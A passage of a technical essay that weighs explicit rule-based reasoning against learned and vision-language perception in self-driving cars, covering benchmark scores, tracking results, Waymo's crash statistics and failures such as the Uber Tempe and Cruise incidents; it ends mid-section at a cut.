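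Some models behaved differently. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on the same multiple-choice questions when the images were black. The lower score is arguably better, because a driver who can't see should not be able to answer. Similarly, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 13 points when the question mentioned that the image was dark. Models given such warnings more often replied that they couldn't tell. They could recognise a bad image but seldom mentioned it unprompted.

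These models are old now, but newer ones still do surprisingly well without visual evidence. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 58% to 63% of the questions on three general video benchmarks without seeing the videos. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from a set of spatial tasks, and scores hardly changed on some but fell by up to 60 points on others. Such results measure how guessable the questions are and don't show that a model ignores an image when it has one, so the drop in score when the visuals are removed is more informative than the score with or without them.

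He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed the camera image from the input to Impromptu-VLA, a driving model with 3 billion parameters, but kept a text description of the car's motion over the past three seconds. The model's average path error on recorded drives rose by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. KE:SAI explains that such a small change is possible because most recorded driving is uneventful, so a network can predict the next few seconds fairly well by assuming that the car will carry on as before.

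In simulated emergencies, removing the image cut the model's safety score by 14.6%, and severely blurring it cut the score by 31.5%. In one scenario with a stationary vehicle ahead, the model braked when it had the image and drove on when it didn't. But it crashed in 76.6% of the scenarios even with a clear image, compared with 79.3% without one. He and colleagues tested only this model, and one that drove better with a clear image could have shown a larger drop in safety without it.

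Driving benchmarks have since become broader. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a successor to DriveBench called USB, which covers unstructured driving, adds 20 kinds of disturbance, and grades the decision and the reasoning separately. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) focuses on reasoning that differs by region.

On LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes from the British company Wayve, NVIDIA reports a score of 79.2 for Alpamayo 2 Super, the highest of 37 models. Qwen3-VL scored 72.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.1 and GPT-4o 56.0. The last two models are well out of date, and NVIDIA gives no score with the images removed, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from better vision.

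### Invented objects and poor spatial judgement

Models can also give reasons that aren't in the scene, and *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that training on written reasons alone does not prevent this. Before reinforcement learning, its model also made the opposite mistake, overlooking the barriers along a stretch of roadworks and describing it as straightforward driving.

Besides using the reasoning reward, NVIDIA also lets Alpamayo 2 Super draw a box around each object it mentions, so that a person or a program can more easily catch an invented object, such as a cyclist. On an internal test, its boxes had an intersection over union of 0.71 with the correct ones, compared with 0.17 for Qwen3-VL. An independent detector would be a stronger check, because the model draws the boxes itself.

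Poor spatial judgement is harder to fix. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) concludes from earlier benchmarks that vision-language models have persistent trouble with how things move and interact, and with matching words to the right objects. Training on driving data may help a little. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports that its driving model averaged 53.96 on spatial tests, compared with 52.99 for the general model Qwen3.5-4B, and kept its broad knowledge.

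Alpamayo's design partly avoids the problem because the text doesn't have to specify the path's exact geometry. The text may be "nudge right", but the action expert uses both the text and the image features to determine how far. In one comparison, acceleration was comfortable in 97% of paths generated with flow matching, against 44% when the model wrote the path as tokens.

### The hidden cyclist and the unseen child

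A driving model needs a memory of the scene as well as general knowledge. Alpamayo-R1's training examples include two seconds of history, and the cyclist in the opening example stays hidden for two seconds, so by the end of that time no image in the model's input shows the cyclist. The model may have learned that cars can hide cyclists, but it has no record that this car is hiding this cyclist. NVIDIA's simulator settings for Alpamayo 2 Super specify only four frames per camera, apparently at ten frames a second, which covers less than half a second.

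The training labels have the same limit. If a human driver slowed down for a cyclist who had gone out of view three seconds earlier, the annotator would have to mark the cause as unobserved. Some researchers are working on longer memory. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight*, for example, has its model reason over a hierarchical memory.

The child behind the parked van, whom the semantic program misses, is a better case for language models. A language model can write that somebody might step out from between parked vans without having a track of that person, because people have written that warning in many driving manuals and accident reports. None of these benchmarks directly measures whether a model gives the warning at the right moments, without slowing down beside every parked vehicle.

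### Rules by another route

Supporters of language models accept much of the case for semantic vision. They agree that pattern matching fails in rare situations, that a car should use everyday knowledge, and that it should be able to give reasons. NVIDIA also suggests using the model's named manoeuvres to search driving archives, which is one of the uses Suchan and colleagues intend for their event logs. But these supporters deny that the knowledge has to be in formal rules that a solver applies while the car is driving.

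Alpamayo's developers wrote quite a few rules. They defined the 15 decisions, programmed detectors to find the moment of each decision, and told annotators to prefer an immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead, to a background one, such as a red light further on. The program that compares words with paths also uses simple symbolic reasoning, so Alpamayo is already a hybrid of language model and logic during training. In the finished model, however, the rules exist only as tendencies in the network's parameters, so nobody can look up the definition of "yield" there or correct it.

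A closer combination could use each method where the other is weak. The semantic program's log is already text-like, and Alpamayo accepts text along with its images. A line recording that a cyclist went behind the turning car 60 frames ago would give the language model the memory it lacks, using only a few extra tokens. But if the tracker were wrong, its error would carry over into the model's reasoning, which could then include a cyclist who wasn't there.

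A language model could also help the semantic program by suggesting events missing from its list. If a clip showed a pedestrian vanishing beside a parked car, the model could propose that the person got in and draft an `enters_vehicle` rule for a programmer to check. This could happen after the drive, when a delay of several seconds does no harm. The solver in the car would still apply only rules that a person had read.

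## Does explicit reasoning make perception more accurate?

Explicit rules are easier for a person to check than a network, but they don't necessarily make a car's perception more accurate. Suchan and colleagues tested whether they do by running a simple tracker on recorded video, with and without reasoning about hidden objects, and scoring both versions against positions marked by annotators.

### The 2021 tracking scores

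The reasoning raised MOTA on all four test sets. KITTI consists of videos filmed from a car. MOT 2017 and MOT 2020 are general tracking benchmarks, and MOT 2020 focuses on crowds. The last three columns split each gain, in percentage points, among the three kinds of error that MOTA counts.

| Test set | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Identity switches | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
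| KITTI, cars | 45.72% | 50.5% | +3.9 | +3.1 | −2.2 |
| KITTI, pedestrians | 28.71% | 32.57% | +3.8 | +5.8 | −5.7 |
| MOT 2017 | 41.4% | 46.2% | 0.0 | +5.1 | −0.3 |
| MOT 2020 | 49.5% | 50.7% | +1.7 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

The KITTI cars show how the division works. Without reasoning, the tracker made 11,182 misses, 785 false alarms and 1,097 identity switches, or 13,064 errors in all. A MOTA of 45.72% means that the errors equal 54.28% of all the times a car appeared in a frame, so there were about 24,070 appearances. With reasoning, the tracker made 10,439 misses, 1,311 false alarms and 165 identity switches. The gain is therefore

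$$\frac{(1{,}097-165)+(11{,}182-10{,}439)+(785-1{,}311)}{24{,}070}=\frac{932+743-526}{24{,}070}\approx 0.048$$

or 4.8 percentage points. The largest part came from keeping the same track for the same car, which is what the reasoning is for. But false alarms rose by two-thirds. The likely reason is that the program keeps a box where it expects a lost car to be, and the car is sometimes somewhere else. The boxes also fitted a little less well, with MOTP falling from 76.89% to 74.76%.

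For pedestrians, the program avoided 642 misses but added 638 false alarms, so nearly all of the net gain came from fewer identity switches. On MOT 2017, identity switches rose slightly, from 779 to 800, and the whole gain came from fewer misses. On MOT 2020, identity switches fell by more than half, from 36,560 to 17,658, but misses went up. Suchan and colleagues say the gain there was small because the cameras film the crowd from slightly above, so few people disappear completely.

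KITTI also has labels for cyclists, but the results cover only cars and pedestrians, so there is no score for cyclists, the kind of road user in the paper's opening example.

### What the comparison leaves open

Suchan and colleagues made the baseline simple on purpose. They call its overlap matching naive and say that improving tracking is not the aim of their research. The KITTI scores are also out of date, because they depend on YOLOv3, which the group has since replaced.

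The code in the group's 2025 release shows how simple the baseline is. In every frame, each track must either take a detection or end, so the tracker drops a car as soon as the detector misses it. The full program keeps lost tracks and also infers why they were lost. A fairer test would include a third tracker that keeps every lost track for about a second without inferring anything. If that tracker did as well as the full program, the gain would be due to keeping lost tracks, and the explanations would have added nothing to accuracy. Neither the 2021 nor the 2025 results include such a tracker.

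The choice of detector mattered much more than the reasoning. With all the rules in place, the program scored 50.5% on KITTI cars with YOLOv3, 37.96% with Faster R-CNN and 30.63% with SSD. Replacing SSD with YOLOv3 raised the score by about 20 points, four times as much as adding the reasoning did. YOLOv3 found 69% of the cars, and SSD found 60%.

### Speed

A tracker in a car also has to keep up with the camera. Suchan and colleagues timed their program on artificial scenes with many overlapping objects:

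| Tracks | Time per frame | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 ms | 42.86 |
| 10 | 31 ms | 31.89 |
| 20 | 62 ms | 16.11 |
| 50 | 512 ms | 1.95 |
| 100 | 3,996 ms | 0.25 |

According to the paper's text, the program can handle up to 20 objects at 30 frames a second, but the paper's table shows it running at only about half that speed with 20 tracks. With 100 tracks it takes four seconds per frame, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 55 metres.

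Twenty objects is a normal number for a driving scene. Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024), in *ROAD-Waymo*, labelled 198,000 frames of driving in American cities and marked an average of about 21 road users and traffic lights per frame. Real scenes may be easier than the artificial ones because fewer objects overlap, and on KITTI the program ran at 33.9 frames a second with YOLOv3, not counting the detector itself, which ran at 45. If the two run one after the other, each frame takes about 22 + 29 = 51 milliseconds, or a little under 20 frames a second. With SSD, the reasoning ran at 46.7 frames a second, but SSD itself ran at only 8.

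To reduce this slowdown, Le-Phuoc and colleagues reuse the solver's work between frames. On KITTI with YOLOv3, their solver took 30 milliseconds per batch of input, compared with 82 for the neural networks, and the whole system ran at 22 frames a second.

Speed remains a problem for related methods. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026) adds answer set programming to an end-to-end driving network, and describes real-time performance in highly dynamic surroundings as a remaining challenge. In *Globally Optimal Multi-Object Tracking with Splitting and Merging*, Mihaylova, Piepenbrock and Textor (2026) used a solver to search for the best possible set of tracks. The solver found substantially better tracks than existing methods but needed a lot of computation. They were tracking cells under a microscope, a task that doesn't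 require real-time results.

### Learned weights and newer trackers

The best evidence that rules improve tracking comes from Le-Phuoc and colleagues, because they compared their program with a tracker that has a memory. DeepSORT extends SORT with a neural network that compares what objects look like, and it stores the appearance of lost objects so that it can recognise them later. These are the MOTA scores on KITTI:

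| Detector | SORT | DeepSORT | Le-Phuoc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49% | 55% | 65% |
| YOLOv3 | 51% | 59% | 67% |
| SSD | 45% | 52% | 63% |

Like DeepSORT, their program compares appearances, so its lead of 8 to 11 points must come from something else. Part of it may come from the rules about how objects enter, leave and hide. But the program also took 35 hours to learn the weights of its rules from labelled KITTI video, while DeepSORT's appearance network learned from a separate dataset. Testing the same rules with hand-picked weights would show how much the learning contributed.

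Plain SORT with YOLOv3 scored 51% in these tests, about the same as the full program by Suchan and colleagues scored on KITTI cars with the same detector. The two teams may have used different scenes and settings, so a difference of a few MOTA points between papers means little, and the similar scores don't show that the reasoning was worthless.

The group's later work also points towards learning. Suchan and colleagues report that Monsen, Suchan and Bhatt (2025) reached 62.0% on a validation split of MOT 2017 after adding neural appearance features and learned weights. The earlier 46.2% was for the seven training scenes, using the benchmark's supplied detections, so some of the 16-point difference may come from the data rather than the method. The rest supports combining rules with learning, but is weak evidence about rules alone.

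Learned trackers score higher still. ByteTrack, released in 2021, reached about 80% on the MOT 2017 test set, but with its own detector and on a different part of the data. The tracker in *FocusTrack* also starts by fine-tuning YOLOv10 on five datasets, including MOT 2017. A tracker like this can score higher because it detects more people, even if it is no better at following them. *Learning a Neural Association Network for Self-supervised Multi-Object Tracking* (Li, 2025) makes a more even comparison between trackers that all use the supplied detections and learn without labelled tracks. To find out how far behind the rule-based trackers are, researchers would need to test them and the learned trackers on the same detections and scenes.

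### Nobody has scored the events

All these numbers measure the accuracy of the tracks, so the program's MOTA would have been the same if it had labelled every occlusion as a detector failure but resumed the same tracks at the same moments. Suchan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure how well the explanations describe "the low-level motion in the scene". Their 2025 paper again gives only MOTA and MOTP for the example in which the program infers that objects are hidden and reappear.

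No published test appears to check whether the inferred events are correct. This is a serious gap, because an investigator would rely on them. A straightforward test would have annotators mark which object went behind which, and when it came out. Researchers could then count how many of these events the program found, and how many it reported that didn't happen. In a simulator, labeling would take almost no work, since the software has every object's position.

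Khan and colleagues do score events, but they define an event differently, as a combination of a road user, an action and a place, such as a car moving in the vehicle lane. They ran well-known networks rather than the newest ones, and the best reached only 6.8% mean average precision on the validation videos. They attribute the low score to the difficulty of getting all three parts right together.

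### Correcting a detector by watching other drivers

Explicit rules can also overrule a detector. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* does this by looking at how other cars behave. If several cars drive straight through what looks like a stop sign, for example, the sign is probably something else. The paper uses the sign only as an illustration, and tests traffic lights and obstacles in the CARLA driving simulator. The system works like this:

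- Neural networks turn the images from six cameras into a map seen from above, and label what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as turning left or changing lanes.
- A clustering program looks for groups of at least two vehicles that do the same thing in the same place within 20 seconds.
- Rules interpret the groups. If a stream of cars is crossing the junction, the light facing the self-driving car must be red. If several cars change lanes far from any junction, something is probably blocking the road.
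- When a rule and the detector disagree, the rule wins.

In eight recordings, the rules raised the accuracy of traffic light detection by between 5 and 56 percentage points, with the largest rise from 25.7% to 81.3%. These gains look less impressive given that the detector on its own, which only had to decide whether a red light applied to the car, was wrong more often than right in five of the eight recordings. In three of those five, reversing all the detector's answers would have been more accurate than using the rules. In one recording, the detector was right 24.5% of the time, so its reversed answers would have been right 75.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the rules.

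The obstacle test had a different flaw, which was that it couldn't reveal false alarms. Every frame in the four recordings contained an obstacle and a group of cars steering around it. The rules scored 100% in all four, but so would a program that always reported an obstacle. In a real car, a false alarm might mean braking hard on an empty road.

A second round of tests, in which the system used the rules only when the detector was unsure, is more convincing. The researchers added noise to the traffic light detector. Its accuracy was between 61% and 79%, and the rules raised it to between 83% and 96%. To test obstacle detection, they put animals on the road that the detector had never seen in training. The detector alone missed all of them. With the rules, the system found 29% of them in one town and 33% in the other, with no false alarms.

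How much of this would carry over to a real car depends on how accurate its detector is. The rules were right about 95% of the time at best and about 70% at worst. If a detector reads 99% of lights correctly and a rule that is right 95% of the time always overrules it, the error rate rises from 1% to 5%. Using the rule only in doubtful cases avoids most of this harm, if the detector is unsure when it is wrong. The rules also need other traffic to observe, so they can't help on an empty road at night. The researchers left out the first few frames after a light turned green because the other cars had not yet started to move.

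### Rules about what cannot be true

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, use rules that don't depend on other cars. They took 22 videos of driving in Oxford, in which each box can carry any combination of 41 labels for the road user, its actions and its location. They wrote 243 requirements that every box must satisfy, such as that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives two more examples, that a motorbike can't be a bus and that a traffic light can't turn left. The requirements reduce the possible combinations of labels from about 2.2 trillion to just under 5 million.

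Giunchiglia and colleagues left out rules that people break, such as the rule that pedestrians should cross at crossings. The remaining rules are much narrower than the common sense that Davis and Marcus discuss, but they hold without exception.

Six neural networks broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because many of the violations may come from boxes that a network wasn't confident enough to label. An unlabelled box breaks exactly two requirements, that every box contains a road user or traffic light and that every road user has a location, and the typical prediction broke about two. But all six networks also reported traffic lights that were red and green at the same time.

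Giunchiglia and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds a penalty during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Pi} = \alpha \sum_i \left(1 - t(r_i)\right)$$

Here $t(r_i)$ measures how well a prediction satisfies requirement $r_i$, from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts. One standard choice for the traffic light rule is

$$t = \min\left(1,\ (1-p_{\text{red}}) + (1-p_{\text{green}})\right)$$

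If a network gives red 0.9 and green 0.6, then $t$ is 0.5 and the penalty is half of $\alpha$. If it lowers green to 0.1, the penalty is zero.

The other remedy corrects the finished prediction by using a solver to find labels that satisfy every requirement, which took about a millisecond. When the solver changed as few labels as possible, accuracy fell slightly for all six networks. Minimising changes doesn't identify which label is wrong, so if a light is labelled both red and green, the solver may well delete the correct colour. When the solver accounted for how reliable the network was on each label, accuracy no longer fell, but it never rose by more than 0.18 points.

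The best network's mean average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 30.78 without the requirements and 31.81 with both the training penalty and the correction step. The penalty alone raised it to 31.78, so the correction added only 0.03. The penalty did not noticeably reduce the number of violations, but the correction made the network's output satisfy the requirements. The published scores use the best of several settings, so even the one-point gain may be slightly overstated.

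Later work suggests that such rules help more when labelled data is scarce. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a version of the training penalty that improved mean average precision by up to 3.95% when only a fifth of the data had labels. This version also cut the memory needed for training from over 100 gibibytes to less than 25, which fits on a modern graphics card.

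Explicit reasoning has been most clearly successful at checking human labels. Khan and colleagues adapted the requirements into a set of 251 for *ROAD-Waymo* and tested their annotators' labels against them. They sent every violation back for correction and repeated this four times, until none were left. As a result, they corrected 6,276 track annotations in a dataset of about 54,000 tracks. One requirement was that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time. Giunchiglia and colleagues had dropped that requirement for the Oxford data because some of the labels there were wrong.

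The rules also transferred between countries more easily than the networks did, with only modest changes. A network trained in Oxford scored 24.1 at detecting road users there, but only 5.3 on the American videos, where a network trained on American data scored 15.4. However, the rules can't find road users that a network has missed, so they don't make up for the Oxford network's lower score.

Researchers can now guarantee that a network's predictions obey its rules, even in large problems. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) adds a final layer that changes a prediction just enough to satisfy the rules. Suppose a network gives three colours the probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and a rule requires the first colour to be right. The layer changes these to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2, so that the first colour becomes the most probable. In a test of finding paths across a game map, every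 path the layer produced was valid, while other methods that could handle maps of that size produced valid paths less than 7% of the time.

Konathala and colleagues tested puzzles and arithmetic, not driving. A network can also satisfy the rules and still be wrong. For example, a network that labels a green light only as red satisfies the traffic light rule. The requirements catch errors that contradict each other, so they usually miss a single confident mistake.

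### Choosing between detectors that disagree

Comparing several detectors can expose such mistakes, because they may not all make the same one. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) trained six detectors on simulated aerial images, one each for rain, snow, fog, dust, falling leaves and clear conditions. They tested the detectors on 15 sets of images, most with mixed weather that none of them had seen in training.

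They first learned rules that flag each detector's likely errors, using only that detector's training data. Their program then uses abduction to choose which detectors to trust for each type of object. For example, it might accept the fog detector's vehicle labels but reject its pedestrian labels. It looks for the combination that labels the most objects while keeping contradictions, such as one object labelled as both a vehicle and a pedestrian, below a set limit.

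An exact solver beat the best single detector on every test set. On average, its F1 score was 13.6% higher and its accuracy 16.6% higher, in relative terms. In one set with severe weather, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.57, but in another it rose only from 0.57 to 0.58. A majority vote among the six detectors did much worse than the best detector alone, with an F1 of 0.18 in the severe set. Most of the detectors were unreliable in any given weather, so the majority was often wrong.

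The method needs very little knowledge of the world, only that an object can't be two things at once, so its designers don't have to foresee rare situations. A car with several cameras and detectors could use the same idea, but nobody has yet shown that it works on the road. Leiva and colleagues used large servers, and their faster, approximate method achieved only part of the gain. When all the kinds of weather were mixed at the same strength, the best single detector had an F1 of 0.18 and the exact solver reached only 0.21. The method can't recover an object that all six detectors have missed, because it only chooses between them.

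## What crash rates and particular failures show

The strongest evidence against the need for semantic vision comes from public roads. Waymo's cars rely almost entirely on learned perception, and they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo's cars had about 182, or 82% fewer.

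If safe driving required hand-written knowledge about hidden road users, these cars should do badly at junctions and around people on foot or on bicycles. They do especially well there:

| Injury crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
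| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The figures don't show how many of those pedestrians and cyclists were out of sight just before the crash. But Waymo says its cars regularly encounter pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind parked cars, and a fleet that handled these encounters badly could hardly have figures this good.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

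The human crash rate is based on police reports from the counties where Waymo operates. The number of passenger vehicles in crashes is divided by the miles people drive such vehicles there, and both figures exclude freeways. A collision between two human drivers counts twice because both drivers' miles are in the total.

Waymo then makes two adjustments. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and to have more crashes. It also allows for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. If the adjustment divides the reported rate by 0.68, the rate without it would be

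$$3.77 \times 0.68 \approx 2.56$$

and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, since Waymo has to report every alleged injury, but it rests on a national estimate that may not fit each city.

San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,023 expected crashes, so it has a large effect on the result. Its benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to the first 56.7 million miles.

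Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles to compare their rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. Human drivers in four of Waymo's cities were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024. At that rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in only about six fatal crashes.

### Independent checks

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did a separate analysis, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They read the crash reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% met this standard, or 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Its rate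 of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate.

That is almost exactly Waymo's own figure, but the two analyses are based on very different numbers. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. They used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. They found that Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes than humans in San Francisco, while Waymo's analysis found 90% fewer. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the reduction in all reportable crashes there was only 35%, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The overall reduction looks solid, but its exact size depends on the benchmark.

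The result for cyclists was less clear. Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists in those 50 million miles, or 1.19 times the human rate, with an uncertainty range of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later figure of nine injuries against 65 expected is much more reassuring, though it comes from the company.

Another difficulty is that the car was empty in 48% of the 64 crashes, so it had no occupants who could be injured. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated this effect across several operators. Among sufficiently serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless ones, compared with 66% of human ones. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Jang compared the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo replies to the same objection that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that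 its airbag crashes are also down by 82%.

Jang also found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a share of driverless cars' crashes less than half as large as their share of human drivers' crashes. In rear-end crashes serious enough to count, the driverless car hit the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was hit. However, operators write the crash descriptions themselves. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but an AI model given only the descriptions identified it as the striking vehicle in just seven.

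All of this concerns Waymo, whose competitors mostly don't publish their mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that there is no common standard for comparing safety claims. For example, a report on New York found that Waymo's cars had serious crashes more often than the city's for-hire drivers, a finding Miller (2026) rejects as simply wrong. By Waymo's count, its cars have had about three serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles. For-hire drivers would have to average more than 90 million miles between such crashes to have a lower rate, so the New York report presumably counted them differently.

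### How much of the record is due to learned perception

A low crash rate is evidence about the whole service, and perception is only one part of it. Waymo says cameras alone aren't enough, and its cars also depend on lidar, radar and separate software that checks each planned path. Automated driving also removes the risk of a drunk, texting or sleeping driver, and Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a car "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

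Waymo's cars can also ask a remote worker for help in uncommon situations, so some of the common sense behind this record comes from people.

The crash record shows that a car can be safe in ordinary city traffic without a logic program that tracks hidden road users. It is much less informative about unusual situations, for which individual failures are more useful.

### Uber in Tempe: a person who kept becoming something new

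In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The report by NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, includes a log of what the car's software recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
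| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar detected Herzberg in plenty of time, and the software tracked her until the crash. But each time the software changed its label for her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It never predicted that she would keep crossing, because it treated an object with no history as stationary and, once a label had lasted long enough to build up some history, assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane.

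A person would have seen somebody, or at least something, moving steadily across the road, and would have braked without having to decide what it was. At 3.9 seconds the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away and travelling at 44.8 miles an hour (20 metres per second). To stop in that distance it needed to brake at

$$\frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 74} \approx 2.7 \text{ m/s}^2$$

which is well below the software's limit of 7. By 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software recognised the emergency, only about 22 metres remained and stopping would have taken around 8.4. The software then held off braking for a full second, because Uber was worried about false alarms and expected the human operator to step in. The operator had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show.

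The unstable labels were a perception failure, but prediction, planning and the company's conduct made them deadly. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no safety manager. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when it can't avoid the collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

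The rules that Suchan and colleagues published in 2021 have a similar flaw, although this looks like an ideal case for explicit common sense. Everyone knows that a thing stays the same when its label changes, but the rules match a detection to a track only if the types agree. When Herzberg's label changed from vehicle to bicycle, their program would have put the vehicle's track on hold and, at best, started a new one for the bicycle, so identity maintenance would have failed just when it was needed.

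Uber's software also contained hand-written assumptions that unknown objects stand still and that pedestrians away from crosswalks have no particular goal. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

### Waymo and the towed pickup

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's account of the recall that followed in February 2024, the cars had detected the pickup, but their software predicted its movement wrongly because the two trucks pointed in different directions. Waymo corrected the software across its fleet within weeks.

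A person sees at once that the pickup will go wherever the tow truck goes. "Attached things move together" is easy to write as a rule, and it also applies to the earlier example of a bicycle strapped to the back of a car. Explicit common sense would most plausibly have prevented this failure, out of all those described here. The rule covers trailers, tow trucks and boats, so nobody would have had to foresee a pickup facing backwards. The rule would still have depended on perception to recognise that the two trucks were joined, and the published semantic program has no relation for that.

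### Cruise in San Francisco: a person under the car

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over to the kerb, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. Teoh and colleagues count this crash and Uber's as the two that were enough to shut down driverless programmes.

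Even a careful driver might have struck her, but few would have driven on. A pedestrian had been directly in front of the bumper, there was a bump, and she was no longer visible. The obvious explanation is that she was under the car. Semantic vision is meant for this kind of abductive reasoning about a hidden person, and a program that had to explain every disappearance would at least have flagged hers as needing an explanation. But the published list of events doesn't include a person going under the program's own car. The program would have had to use another explanation, such as a missed detection, and any of these might have let the car drive on.

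Cruise chose a simpler fix, recalling 950 cars so that they would stay put after this kind of collision. A car following that rule doesn't need to locate the person, so the rule works even if perception is badly wrong. Cruise added to the damage by failing to give the federal safety regulator a full account of the dragging, and it agreed to a consent order in 2024.

### School buses and closed roads

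American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around its front while children were getting off. Waymo said the car couldn't see the lights or the stop arm from the angle at which it approached. Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that term, some after Waymo had updated its software. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars.

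If Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta case is right, common sense would have helped. A driver who sees children getting off a school bus assumes that its lights are on, just as people who see a tablecloth assume there is a table. But the law about school buses is already an explicit rule that any company operating in Texas or Georgia would have known, so writing it down again wouldn't help a car that failed to recognise when it applied.

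The same problem may explain the freeway failures of 2026. In May, Waymo paused freeway driving in several cities to improve how its cars respond to construction zones. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that on November 5 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101. Around the same time, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

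California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department noted that the construction incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions, and it also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts this as the second freeway halt of the year. To return to the state's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

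The public statements describe what the cars did but not what they detected. The cars may have missed the cones, or they may have detected every cone and still planned a path between them. Explicit common sense could help only with the second mistake. A human driver also understands why patrol cars are blocking the lanes, and doesn't treat them as slow traffic to overtake. The semantic program's rules don't cover this knowledge of people's intentions, but a language model probably has it.

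### A child behind a parked car

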